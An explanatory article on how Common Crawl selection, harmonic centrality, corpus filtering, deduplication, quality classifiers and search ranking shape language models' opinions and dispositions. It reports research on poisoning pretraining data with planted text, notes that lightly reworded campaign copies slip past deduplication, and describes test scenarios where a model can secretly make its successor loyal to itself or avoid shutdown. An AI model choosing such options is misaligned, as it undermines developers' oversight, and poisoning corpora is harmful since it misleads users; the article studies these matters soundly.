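# How web prominence and search ranking shape the opinions and values of language models

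## The two routes from a web page to a model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, which learn largely from text on the web. Many chatbots also search the web while they write an answer. In both cases, some pages have far more influence than others. A source's prominence is its share of the text a model processes. A source can be prominent because many sites link to it, crawlers collect a lot of it, other pages repeat it, or search engines rank it high.

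Around 13 percent of eligible voters in the UK may have used conversational AI to inform their vote, according to an estimate cited in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025). If prominence on the web carries over into what models say, a publisher, company or government that gains prominence may also gain some influence over those voters. How that could happen depends on the route the text takes from the web page to the model's answer.

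### Through training

A parents' association might put up a web page calling for free childcare three days a week. The page would contain the number of nursery places in the town, a case for the policy and, at the bottom, a thread of readers' comments.

Before a model can learn from the page, it has to be found by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Many developers rely on the public archive of the nonprofit Common Crawl. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for Mozilla, reports that the archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. The crawler gives priority to domains that many other sites link to, so a small association's site may be missing.

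If the crawler saves the page, the developers' software extracts the readable text from the page's code and filters it. The filters include simple rules about length and repetition, a language check, and a quality classifier, which is a small model that scores pages so that developers can drop those with low scores. Most pages fail at least one of these filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) applied the filters behind Dolma 3, the corpus of the open model OLMo 3, to Common Crawl pages with comment threads. Of the pages whose comments survived text extraction, 7.2 percent passed. Some of the pages that failed were simply not in English.

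The surviving text goes into the pretraining corpus. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in the text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The association's page contributes many tiny adjustments, mixed with those from millions of other pages. The model does not store the page as a document that anyone could look up or delete.

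Developers usually add a shorter stage on more selected text, which they call midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. According to Ceron and colleagues, the developers of OLMo 3 used 90 percent of the computation for pretraining and midtraining on the 4.05-terabyte Dolma 3 dataset, and the remaining 10 percent on a filtered set of 180 gigabytes.

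The result is a base model, which can continue any text but does not reliably follow instructions and may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example dialogues and then pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. For OLMo 3, the dialogues come to 3 gigabytes and the pairs to 810 megabytes, together less than a thousandth of the size of Dolma 3. Post-training is best thought of as changing which of the model's learned patterns appear in its answers. Experiments are needed to measure how much the earlier training still affects those answers.

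### Through search

The same page can also reach a user through retrieval, which involves no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A search engine's crawler visits the page and adds it to an index. Later, somebody asks a chatbot whether childcare should be free. The chatbot sends one or more search queries, gets back ranked lists of pages, and places text from some of them, including the association's page, in the model's input next to the question. The model then writes its answer from that input.

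The most obvious difference between the routes is speed. OpenAI tells site owners that its search results can take about 24 hours to reflect a change to robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may fetch. On the training route, new text can affect answers only after a new crawl and then a new or updated model. OpenAI also runs separate crawlers for the two purposes, so the parents' association could allow OAI-SearchBot, which is for search, and block GPTBot, which is for training.

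What the model learns in training stays in its weights for as long as anyone uses that model, and it can affect answers to questions that have little to do with childcare. A retrieved page affects the answer being written, and can affect later answers only if it still ranks high enough to be retrieved again.

Chatbots that search the web cite sources, but only some of the pages they consult. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. An answer from the weights alone gives users no sources to check, which matters when a page is wrong. If the association corrects its count of nursery places, a search can pick up the new figure once the index has updated, but a model that learned the old figure keeps it, as do older copies of the crawl. When somebody has planted text to change a model's behaviour, which researchers call poisoning,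 Graf and colleagues warn that the model may have to be retrained from scratch.

### What "prominence" can mean

Three different quantities go by this name, and they need not move together.

*Frequency in a corpus* is how often a text, or a claim in its various wordings, appears in the training data. *Link centrality* is a property of a site and depends on the links that lead to it. Common Crawl uses a score called harmonic centrality, which rises with the number and closeness of the linking sites. *Search rank* is a page's position in the results for a particular query, so the childcare page may come first for the name of the town and not appear at all for "family policy".

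A site's centrality on the web can differ greatly from how often its text appears in a corpus. Wikipedia is among the most heavily linked sites on the web, yet Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. Conversely, a press release that hundreds of obscure sites reprint can be frequent in a crawl even though none of those sites is central, unless the developers remove the duplicates.

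Search rank has the most direct connection with a single answer, though estimates of how strong that connection is differ. *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that ChatGPT cited 43.8 percent of the pages it ranked first and 3.5 percent of those at ranks 11 to 20. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found a much smaller decline, with two versions of ChatGPT still citing 24.0 and 19.0 percent of pages beyond position 15. The size of the advantage evidently depends a good deal on which list of pages a study counts and which version of ChatGPT it tests.

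### Facts, opinions and dispositions

A model may learn different things from the same text. The number of nursery places is a factual claim that someone can check, while the view that childcare ought to be free is an opinion on a contested matter. A model could learn that the association holds this opinion, and report it correctly, without adopting it.

Researchers can speak of a model's opinions without assuming that it believes anything. They look for stable patterns in its output. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) defines a political bias on a policy as giving the same verdict however the question is phrased. It reserves the term "political worldview" for models whose verdicts are also consistent across policies.

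A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as admitting a mistake or hiding it. The childcare page is unlikely to teach a disposition, but text about how AI systems behave might, because a model continuing the words of "an AI assistant" draws on the text about AI assistants in its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines a base model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours from which it draws when a prompt casts it in a particular role, where "aligned" means, roughly, in keeping with what its developers and users intend. Evidence that a page changed a model's facts is not evidence that it changed the model's dispositions, and experiments on the two are quite different.

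### Four measures and their weak points

**Agreement with policy statements.** *Example: does the model agree that childcare should be free for all parents on at least three days a week?*

That statement is one of 239 that Ceron and colleagues used, all from questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries find a matching party. Each comes in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a statement of the opposite. Combined with 12 ways of putting the question, that makes 72 prompts, and the model answers each 30 times, for 2,160 answers per statement. The stance of model *m* on policy *p* is then

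$$\text{Stance}(p,m)=\frac{1}{|J_p|}\sum_{j\in J_p} a_{p,j}\,r_{m,j}$$

where $J_p$ is the set of statements that bear on the policy, $a_{p,j}$ is 1 if agreeing with statement *j* favours the policy and −1 if it goes against it, and $r_{m,j}$ is the model's response on a scale from −1 to 1. A result near 1 or −1 means steady support or opposition. Near 0, the model wavers.

This repetition is needed because single answers are unreliable. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Such small rewordings produced contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions. The model's overall position also moved a long way, though it stayed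 in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart.

Newer models still have this problem. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues and found that the stance held across all the prompting methods in 118 of 216 cases, a little over half. Averaging over many wordings helps, but it makes a score near zero hard to interpret. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) sampled 300 test set-ups per model and showed that a model that guesses at random, or always picks the first option, scores exactly in the centre when results are averaged over the orderings. A small model with a score near zero may therefore be moderate, or it may not be responding to the content at all. Base models raise the same doubt because they follow the instructions poorly and give weak signals.

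Agreement with general statements may not predict how a model votes on specific proposals. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found 66 models left of centre on a Swiss voter questionnaire. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, and most of them agreed best with the centre parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side its votes favoured, though a test of eight models could have detected only a very strong relationship. The questionnaire is more reliable for comparing models that have all answered the same questions. Barmettler cites Sakhawat and colleagues (2026), who found that the identity of the model explained over 90 percent of the variance in scores and the phrasing under 2 percent.

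**Paired comparison of open answers.** *Example: put one question about China's leaders in Chinese and in English, and ask a reader which answer is more favourable to them.*

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, nine people made such comparisons blind and picked the answer to the Chinese prompt in 75.3 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This measure is the closest to everyday use, because the model can write as it normally would and the researchers repeated the test with questions from real users. But the percentage shows only the direction of the difference, so it would not reveal whether both answers were critical of the government, with one slightly less so.

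The result also depends on the judge, which is often another language model. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used three such judges to sort open-ended answers to political questions into against, neutral and for. Pairs of judges chose the same category for 70 to 78 percent of answers from open-weight models and 40 to 58 percent of answers from closed commercial models. Open-ended answers also varied more from run to run than multiple-choice ones.

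**Difference in log-likelihood between two completions.** *Example: after a question about cars for rough roads, is "Citroen is better than Renault" more probable than the same sentence with the names swapped?*

This method measures how probable a model finds a given text, so the model does not have to write anything. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token. Graf and colleagues computed it for both versions of an answer, over 20 pairs that were not in the training data, and counted how often the version favouring the chosen brand had the higher log-likelihood. This works well on base models because it does not require them to follow instructions. The results need to be compared with those of a model that has seen no planted text. Even such models favoured the chosen name in 51 to 57 percent of answer pairs,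 averaged over three pairs of companies, so a score of 60 percent is weaker evidence of an effect than it seems.

A count of wins leaves out their size, and a shift in probabilities may be too small to change what the model writes. The probabilities can also change with the wording of a question. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports a case in which Llama 3.1 8B's more probable answer changes from "no" to "yes" between two paraphrases of the same question.

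**Forced choice between two actions.** *Example: a model has to design its successor; does it make the new model faithful to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to its own?*

Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios of this kind with help from another model, Claude Opus 4.5. In each, the misaligned option has some practical appeal, such as more resources or avoiding a shutdown. They put every scenario in eight formats, with the two options in both orders, and report how often the model being tested picks the misaligned one. This measure comes nearest to a disposition, but the model only picks an option and does not carry it out. They say their figures reflect "propensities rather than execution".

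Forcing a model to choose can also distort its answers, as can any questionnaire without a middle option. When Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction to choose, all ten of their models often failed to pick an option. In a sample of 100 such replies, 63 gave arguments for both sides. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from the format, since the model it tested gave balanced surveys of opinion when it could finish a sentence freely. Forced-choice results may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary conversation, but they are more relevant where people demand a one-word verdict or where software built on a model requires a yes or a no.

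*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the answer options matter. The study asked 24 models to rank values in the abstract and then to choose between actions in dilemmas where those values clash. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" about the abstract values, they did so in 48 to 100 percent of cases. For one large Llama model, dropping those undecided answers raised the rank correlation between stated values and forced choices from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

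One way around this is to have models carry out what they choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The 6.9-billion-parameter base models in *Alignment Pretraining* were too weak for tests that involve long tasks and tool use, so for them we have to rely on the multiple-choice scenarios.

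## How a web crawl chooses which sites to collect

Common Crawl's crawler finds far more pages than it can save. In early 2023, an average monthly crawl held about 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses, according to slides by the archive's crawl engineer (Nagel 2023, *Common Crawl*). The software chooses among these addresses mostly by links and dates, and hardly at all by content. For example, Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech because researchers may want to study it. Spam is the only content that staff exclude by hand, according to Baack's interviews with them.

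### The selection, step by step

The process starts from a database of about 25 billion addresses. New addresses come from links in the previous crawl, from a one-day side crawl that begins at the home pages of 40 million sites, and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. The software adds only a sample of what it finds, chosen partly at random and partly by rank. It deletes addresses that the crawler has not come across for 13 months.

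Common Crawl ranks each domain (the part of an address that an owner registers, such as wikipedia.org) by its harmonic centrality. It calculates the ranks from the links in three monthly crawls and uses them to guide the next three. The software also turns the domain's score into a score for each of its pages.

A page's chances then depend on the date as well. Nagel explained this step on Common Crawl's mailing list, in reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. Written as a formula, the score that decides whether an address goes on the list for the next crawl is roughly

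$$g = s + a\,t_{\text{fetched}} - b\,t_{\text{seen}} - p$$

where $s$ is the page's own score, $t_{\text{fetched}}$ is the number of days since the crawler last fetched the page, and $t_{\text{seen}}$ is the number of days since it last came across the address. The constants $a$ and $b$ are small, and $p$ is a penalty for a page that was missing or unchanged at the last visit. Pages that the crawler has never fetched get a larger bonus.

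The software skips every address whose $g$ is below a threshold. A few pages have an $s$ high enough to pass in almost every crawl, while others pass only after a delay. As long as the crawler keeps finding links to a page, $t_{\text{seen}}$ stays near zero, so a page that is $\delta$ below the threshold reaches it after about $\delta/a$ days.

The crawl also limits how many addresses it takes from each domain. In 2022 the limit ranged from 35 million for the top domains to 1,000 for new domains and those at the bottom of the ranking. The software takes a domain's addresses in order of score until it reaches the limit. A parents' association with forty pages is well under even the lowest limit, so only the threshold matters for a site like that. For a newspaper with a million articles, the rank affects how many of them the archive can hold.

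Finally, Common Crawl limits the size of the whole crawl and adjusts the threshold to stay within that limit. It reports that the October 2026 crawl contained 2.16 billion pages. Its director told Baack that a crawl ten times the size would include more low-ranked pages and more junk.

### A sample of samples

Baack reported in 2024 that about half of each crawl consisted of addresses that earlier crawls had fetched. The share has recently been higher. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 479 million new addresses among 2.10 billion pages, so 77 percent were repeats. The August share was about 67 percent, based on figures in Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

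Baack describes the archive as "samples of samples", since the software samples pages from domains that are themselves a sample. Nobody can say what share of the web the archive covers. When Allison (2025) asked the mailing list in *CC as % of the web?*, the computer scientist Henry Thompson answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places". He had earlier explained, in reply to Behrendt (2022), *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, that the web has no fixed size because servers create many pages on request.

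It is easier to estimate what share of reachable pages a crawler collects. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) does this from the overlap between successive crawls. If each crawl collects a random fraction $c$ of the reachable addresses, and a fraction $\alpha$ of addresses survives from one crawl to the next, then about $c\,\alpha^k$ of the addresses in one crawl should appear again $k$ crawls later. Extending this curve back to $k = 0$ gives $c$, which was estimated at 46 percent for 15 crawls of German university sites.

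Estimating a crawl's coverage from its overlap with other crawls assumes roughly random sampling. A crawler that returns to the same well-linked pages each time produces extra overlap, so its coverage looks better than it is. Three Common Crawl engineers have since applied this kind of analysis to the archive's own domains (Common Crawl, 2026). The simple model did not fit, but a model with a persistent core of domains and others that come and go fitted better. A site in that core has a lasting advantage over one that appears only occasionally.

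### Harmonic centrality

The harmonic centrality of a site $x$ is

$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of link steps that lead from another site $y$ to $x$. A site that links directly to $x$ adds 1, a site two steps away adds ½, and a site with no path to $x$ adds nothing.

Suppose 1,000 sites link to a hub, and no site links to any of the 1,000. The hub then links to a new site, which has no other incoming links. Elsewhere, 100 isolated sites link to a third site.

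| Site | Direct links | Calculation | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hub | 1,000 | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |
| New site with a link from the hub | 1 | 1 + 1,000 × ½ | 501 |
| Site with links from 100 isolated sites | 100 | 100 × 1 | 100 |

One link from the right place is therefore worth five times as much as a hundred links from nowhere in particular.

Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) correctly describes the score as a measure of how easily one can reach a site from all the others. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking*, a post on Common Crawl's blog, reverses the direction of the links, describing a high-scoring domain as one that "can reach many other domains through fewer link hops". If that were true, owners could raise their own scores simply by linking to popular sites.

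PageRank, the measure that Google made famous, works differently:

$$PR(x)=\sum_{y\to x}\frac{PR(y)}{L(y)}$$

The sum covers only the sites that link directly to $x$, and $L(y)$ is the number of links going out from $y$. Full versions of the formula also give every site a small constant share. A link is worth more if it comes from an important site and less if that site links to many others. If the hub in the example linked to 500 sites, the new site would receive 1/500 of the hub's PageRank, but its harmonic centrality would still be 501.

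Common Crawl used PageRank until 2012. It then relied on lists of addresses donated by other organisations, mainly the search engine blekko, and switched to harmonic centrality in 2017 after those donations had dwindled. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives spam as the reason for choosing harmonic centrality. The owner of a link farm, a group of sites that exist only to link to one another, can inflate a page's PageRank by passing PageRank around the group. Each fake site adds at most 1 to a harmonic centrality score, which is very little in a graph of 135 million domains, the size *CC rank checker* gives for October 2026.

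Some spam gets through anyway. In October 2017 the crawler collected 56 million pages, 1.5 percent of that crawl, from a cluster of spam sites. Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains per domain and looking for low-ranked domains with suspiciously many subdomains or outgoing links. Buying expired domains may be a cheaper way to cheat. The search consultant Yesilyurt (2026) found in *The Hidden Authority Signal* that some still had decent ranks, which a buyer might inherit.

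A site can rank high without having much to read. The graph includes links to images, scripts and fonts. In the late 2025 ranking that Yesilyurt reproduces, googleapis.com, which supplies such files to other sites, is second and Wikipedia is 14th. Ranks can also change quickly. *CC rank checker* shows helpscout.com rising from about 88,000th to 2,239th in one month.

It is unclear how well the ranking picks out worthwhile sites. In the discussion that Behrendt started, Greg Lindahl, now Common Crawl's chief technology officer, wished for an independent measure of whether the ranking worked. Nagel had compared it with other public rankings and could not tell which was better.

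### What keeps a well-linked site out

Rank affects only what the crawler tries to fetch. Site owners can block the crawler in robots.txt, and Common Crawl follows those rules. Facebook has the highest harmonic centrality of any site, yet Baack lists it among the sites that block the crawler from most or all of their pages. The crawler cannot follow links on blocked pages, so it will not find an article that people share only on Facebook.

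About 492,000 sites mention the crawler in robots.txt, and roughly 95 percent of them block it, according to Relevant Audience's *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit*. Other sites block it at the network level, sometimes through a default setting that the owner never changed.

To avoid overloading servers, the crawler also waited at least five seconds between requests to the same host under the 2023 settings, which allows at most about 240,000 pages per host in a two-week crawl. This limit affects very large sites the most. Common Crawl warns in its statistics for the December 2025 crawl that highly ranked domains "tend to be underrepresented". YouTube ranks sixth by harmonic centrality but supplied only 0.013 percent of the pages, and Wikipedia supplied 0.2 percent. The largest share, 0.9 percent, came from the blogging service blogspot.com, whose pages are spread over 244,000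 separate hosts.

A paywall keeps an article out of a crawl only if the site's server withholds the text until the reader logs in. Some publishers send the whole article and rely on JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, to hide it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so it can save the full text. According to Yesilyurt's summary, a November 2025 investigation by *The Atlantic* found millions of articles from the *New York Times*, *The Economist* and other paid publications in Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl called several of the magazine's claims false and misleading, and denied going behind paywalls.

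The same limitation affects sites that load their text through JavaScript, because the archive then stores the page without that text. If the parents' association built its page that way, its case for free childcare would not get into the corpus, however many links the page had.

Language also affects the selection. According to Nagel's slides, the crawler runs from Virginia and its requests list English as the preferred language, so a site with several language versions may send the English one. In 2022, 46.6 percent of the pages were in English.

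### Crawling for training value

A crawler can also prioritize pages by their estimated quality. Most crawled pages fail the developers' filters, so *CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) presents a crawler that looks for pages likely to pass them. It fetches the pages that its current batch links to, scores each with a quality classifier, and adds them to a queue. The 10,000 highest-scoring pages in the queue join the corpus and supply the links for the next round.

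The researchers simulated this on a stored copy of 900 million English pages. The crawl started from 10,000 random addresses and stopped at 20 million pages. They then trained a small model of 411 million parameters on those pages and tested it on 23 benchmark tasks. For comparison, they ran one crawler that prioritized the pages with the most incoming links and another that chose pages at random. They also ran versions of these two crawlers that each collected 40 million pages and kept the half that the classifier rated higher. As an upper bound, they trained a model on pages from the best-rated tenth of the whole collection.

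| Crawler | Pages collected | Pages used | Score as share of upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| By training value | 20 million | 20 million | 95.3% |
| Random | 20 million | 20 million | 78.1% |
| Random | 40 million | 20 million | 87.7% |
| Most incoming links | 20 million | 20 million | 69.5% |
| Most incoming links | 40 million | 20 million | 83.3% |

Choosing pages by links did worse than choosing them at random. Yu and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the link-based crawler would need 96 million pages to match their own crawler, which needs only 21 percent as many. However, their crawler has to fetch a page before scoring it, and counting those extra visits raises the figure to 48 percent.

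The experiment did not quite test Common Crawl's method, because it counted direct links rather than measuring harmonic centrality. The new site in the earlier example has only one direct link but a harmonic centrality of 501. The same classifier guided the crawler and defined the upper bound, which probably favours the new method. The benchmarks covered reasoning, language and knowledge, not opinions. Still, the number of links to a page correlated only weakly with the classifier's score, so a well-linked page may well fail the filters later. If developers adopted this kind of crawler, a page's chance of being collected would depend less on its links and more on its resemblance to text the classifier scores highly.

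### From a high rank to a model's favour

Search marketers have begun to treat harmonic centrality as something to improve. According to Burns, they reason that Common Crawl visits high-ranking sites more often, so those sites appear in more of the monthly archives and make up more of the training data. Yesilyurt suggests that this might give models a "baseline familiarity" with such sites and lead models to recommend them more. In *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (2026), which announces a guide for marketers, Common Crawl encourages the idea by likening inclusion in training data to a ranking factor.

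Nagel confirmed to Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, that a domain's rank determines how many of its addresses Common Crawl's software samples. It is less clear that a high rank brings more frequent visits. The pages with the very highest scores get into nearly every crawl, but Lindahl explained in July 2026 that the crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. For Common Crawl's website, the number of pages the crawler has on record is rising steadily along with the site's rank, but each crawl fetches far fewer pages than are on record.

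Developers decide whether to train a model on those pages. Baack found that at least 30 of 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl, and that it supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens in GPT-3's training corpus. Those figures describe older models, and the developers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 had already stopped disclosing their data. Today's frontier labs reveal little about theirs, and they also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Developers of open models still use Common Crawl, but a site's rank in it may have little effect on what the leading commercial models learn.

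Developers combine many monthly crawls and then remove duplicate pages, which reduces the advantage of being crawled often. If a page appears unchanged in twelve crawls, deduplication across all of them leaves one copy. A site with more distinct pages in the archive keeps its advantage, provided that those pages pass the filters. Developers can then change the proportions of the sources. According to *Common Crawl Visibility Checker*, Common Crawl made up only about 60 percent of GPT-3's training by weight, well below its share of the tokens, because OpenAI sampled other sources more heavily.

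The last step in the argument, that greater weight in the training data leads a model to favour a site, rests on correlation. Burns notes that Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia rank near the top of the web graph and are also among the sites that language models cite most. But many of those citations come from live search, where a high Google ranking is a separate advantage. Facebook also fits the argument poorly because it blocks Common Crawl from most or all of its pages, though a model could still learn a lot about it from other sites. Famous sites attract both links and mentions, so links and mentions would be correlated even if the crawler ignored links entirely.

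Yesilyurt admits that nobody knows whether the ranks predict anything independently of such factors, yet ends the article by calling them "one of the cleaner predictors of AI citations". A fair test would compare sites that are equally well known but differ in harmonic centrality, and ask the models about them with web search turned off.

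## How filtering and mixing decide what a model reads

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open model, is one of the most detailed public accounts of how developers turn crawled pages into training text. It describes how the institute built the web part of Dolma 3 from 104 Common Crawl archives dating from 2013 to 2024.

| Step | Pages left | Removed at this step |
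|---|---|---|
| Raw pages | 252.6 billion | |
| Rules and language check | 38.7 billion | 85% |
| Exact duplicates | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Near duplicates | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 1% |
| Selection by quality and topic | 3.15 billion | 67% |

Only 1.2 percent of the pages reach the model, though the selection is less harsh than it seems because the archives hold many copies of the same pages. In other languages the losses can be larger. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for mobile phones, started with 2.3 billion pages from one crawl and had 3.7 million left, or 0.16 percent, before a final quality filter. Most of the removed pages were presumably not in German.

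### Rules and the language check

After extracting the readable text, the software checks each page's address against blocklists meant to catch spam and pornography. This step removed about 1 percent of the pages. Dolma 3 takes some of its banned words from *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which also blocked 4.6 million domains outright.

Simple rules about the text removed far more. Pages that were too short or too long made up 40 percent of the pool. Another 22 percent had too many symbols or too few letters, and 13 percent were too repetitive. The software also deletes individual lines that contain many digits or stock phrases such as "items in cart", and drops any page with fewer than five sentences.

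These rules could easily remove the parents' association's page. They might delete the line giving the number of nursery places because it contains digits, and they would discard entirely a page made up of a table, a slogan and three sentences. The rules apply regardless of the page's views on childcare.

The language check comes late in the sequence and keeps pages that a classifier rates as at least 65 percent likely to be English. It removed only 2.4 percent of the pool, although more than half of Common Crawl's pages are in other languages, so the earlier rules must already have removed most of the non-English pages. The RefinedWeb pipeline checked language earlier and removed about half of its pages at that step. The share that a step removes therefore depends a good deal on its place in the order.

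A language filter's cut-off matters most for writing that differs from the standard language. C4, an influential corpus made from a 2019 web crawl, kept only pages rated at least 99 percent likely to be English, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) warns that a language filter might rate Dutch dialects as "less Dutch" and remove them more readily. The GPT-NL team adjusts the thresholds separately for each dataset after looking at borderline examples.

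### Deduplication

Exact duplicates are easy to find, because identical texts produce the same short code, or hash. To find near duplicates, the software breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five tokens and compares the sets. The similarity of pages $A$ and $B$ is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together. Comparing every pair of 12.7 billion pages would take far too long, so a method called MinHash picks out likely pairs. With the settings in *Olmo 3*, the probability of picking out a pair with similarity $s$ is $1-(1-s^{11})^{26}$. That comes to 90 percent at a similarity of 0.8 and about 1 percent at 0.5. The software then checks the pairs directly and keeps the most recent version of each page.

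A press release that hundreds of sites reprint will therefore usually count once, but light rewording is enough to make copies count separately. Replacing one token in every 25 alters a fifth of the five-token sequences and lowers the similarity to about 0.67. At that level, MinHash would detect the pair only about a quarter of the time. If the members of a campaign each write their own version of a claim, every version counts in the corpus.

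Deduplication also discards information about how many copies of a page exist. *Olmo 3* cites evidence that pages with more copies on the web tend to be slightly better. The developers removed the copies and later repeated the pages that their own classifier scored highly, so repetition in the training data depended on the classifier's scores instead of the number of copies on the web.

The developers of FineWeb, another widely used corpus, leave more of the web's repetition in place. They remove near duplicates only within each monthly crawl because removing them across all crawls brought little benefit, according to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025). A page that Common Crawl fetches in twelve different months can therefore appear twelve times in FineWeb, which favours the sites the crawler visits most regularly.

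### How a quality classifier works

To build a quality classifier, developers collect a pile of good examples and a pile of ordinary web pages, and train a small model to tell them apart. Dolma 3 uses a fast and simple type called fastText. In simplified form, the score of a page $d$ is

$$q(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\bar{x}_d+b)}}$$

where $\bar{x}_d$ is the average of the vectors (lists of numbers) that stand for the page's words and short phrases. Training adjusts the vectors, $w$ and $b$ so that good examples score close to 1 and ordinary pages close to 0.

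The score estimates how likely the page is to have come from the good pile. It does not measure accuracy, so a false page can score as high as an equally fluent true one. Developers use the score to rank pages, so the cut-off can be low. DCLM, the corpus whose method Dolma 3 largely follows, keeps pages that score above 0.018, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). A page can therefore pass even if the classifier rates it as 98 percent likely to be an ordinary web page. For the late training of an earlier model, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the institute raised the cut-off to 0.033, which kept about two thirds of the web pages it had used in pretraining.

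The results then depend on which texts developers choose as good examples, and those choices have changed over the years. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. For GPT-3, it trained a classifier. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) lists the classifier's good examples as Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText. The classifier therefore scored other pages by their similarity to text that Reddit users had upvoted or that Wikipedia editors and published authors had written.

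Dolma 3's good examples come from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and from three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, including WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. A page now scores well if it reads like a helpful answer to a question. The parents' association might do better with a page that explains how childcare funding works than with a passionate open letter making the same case.

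FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected using a language model's judgments of educational value. Its developers had Llama 3 70B rate how educational a sample of pages was on a scale from 0 to 5, then trained a classifier to imitate the ratings. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of school and university knowledge, while those trained on DCLM did better on tests of everyday common sense. The paper attributes DCLM's advantage to its more varied and conversational text, and settles on a mixture of 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM.

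One such classifier can shape several corpora. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, lists educational subsets of FineWeb and DCLM among its training data, and the same classifier selected both subsets. Using a different language model as the judge might not change much. In a test for *Essential-Web v1.0*, six people and two language models labelled web pages by subject, type, depth of reasoning and level of education. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.38 and 0.54 for pairs of people, but 0.81 for the two models. A corpus labelled by a model loses the variety of judgement found among people.

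### Topics, repetition and mixing

A single cut-off for all pages would favour topics whose usual style resembles the good examples. Dolma 3 avoids this by first sorting pages into 24 topics, such as politics, religion and software, and then ranking them by quality within each topic. The bottom 40 percent of every topic goes, and the best pages appear several times. The number of copies of a page at quality percentile $x$ follows the curve

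$$f(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x<0.4\\ C\,(x-0.4)^p\,e^{\lambda(x-0.4)} & x\ge 0.4\end{cases}$$

The developers choose $C$, $p$ and $\lambda$ separately for each topic, so that the topic supplies the desired number of tokens and its best pages appear at most seven times on average. Where the average is below 1, only that fraction of the pages is included. A page in the top 5% of its topic may appear seven times, while one just below the 40th percentile does not appear.

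This makes the choice of topic important, but the topic classifier is right only about 76 percent of the time. It correctly labels 64 percent of the pages about education and jobs. If it labels the childcare page as politics instead, the page is compared with different texts, and the same quality score may fall on the other side of the cut-off.

Repeating the best pages worked better than keeping fewer pages. The institute tested this on models with one billion parameters, measuring how many bits a model needed per byte of the correct answers, where lower is better. On general questions, the new method scored 1.000, compared with 1.031 for the best of the simple cut-offs. The improvement was much larger in maths and programming. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) argues that relying on a single quality score also leaves a lot of useful text in the lower tiers.

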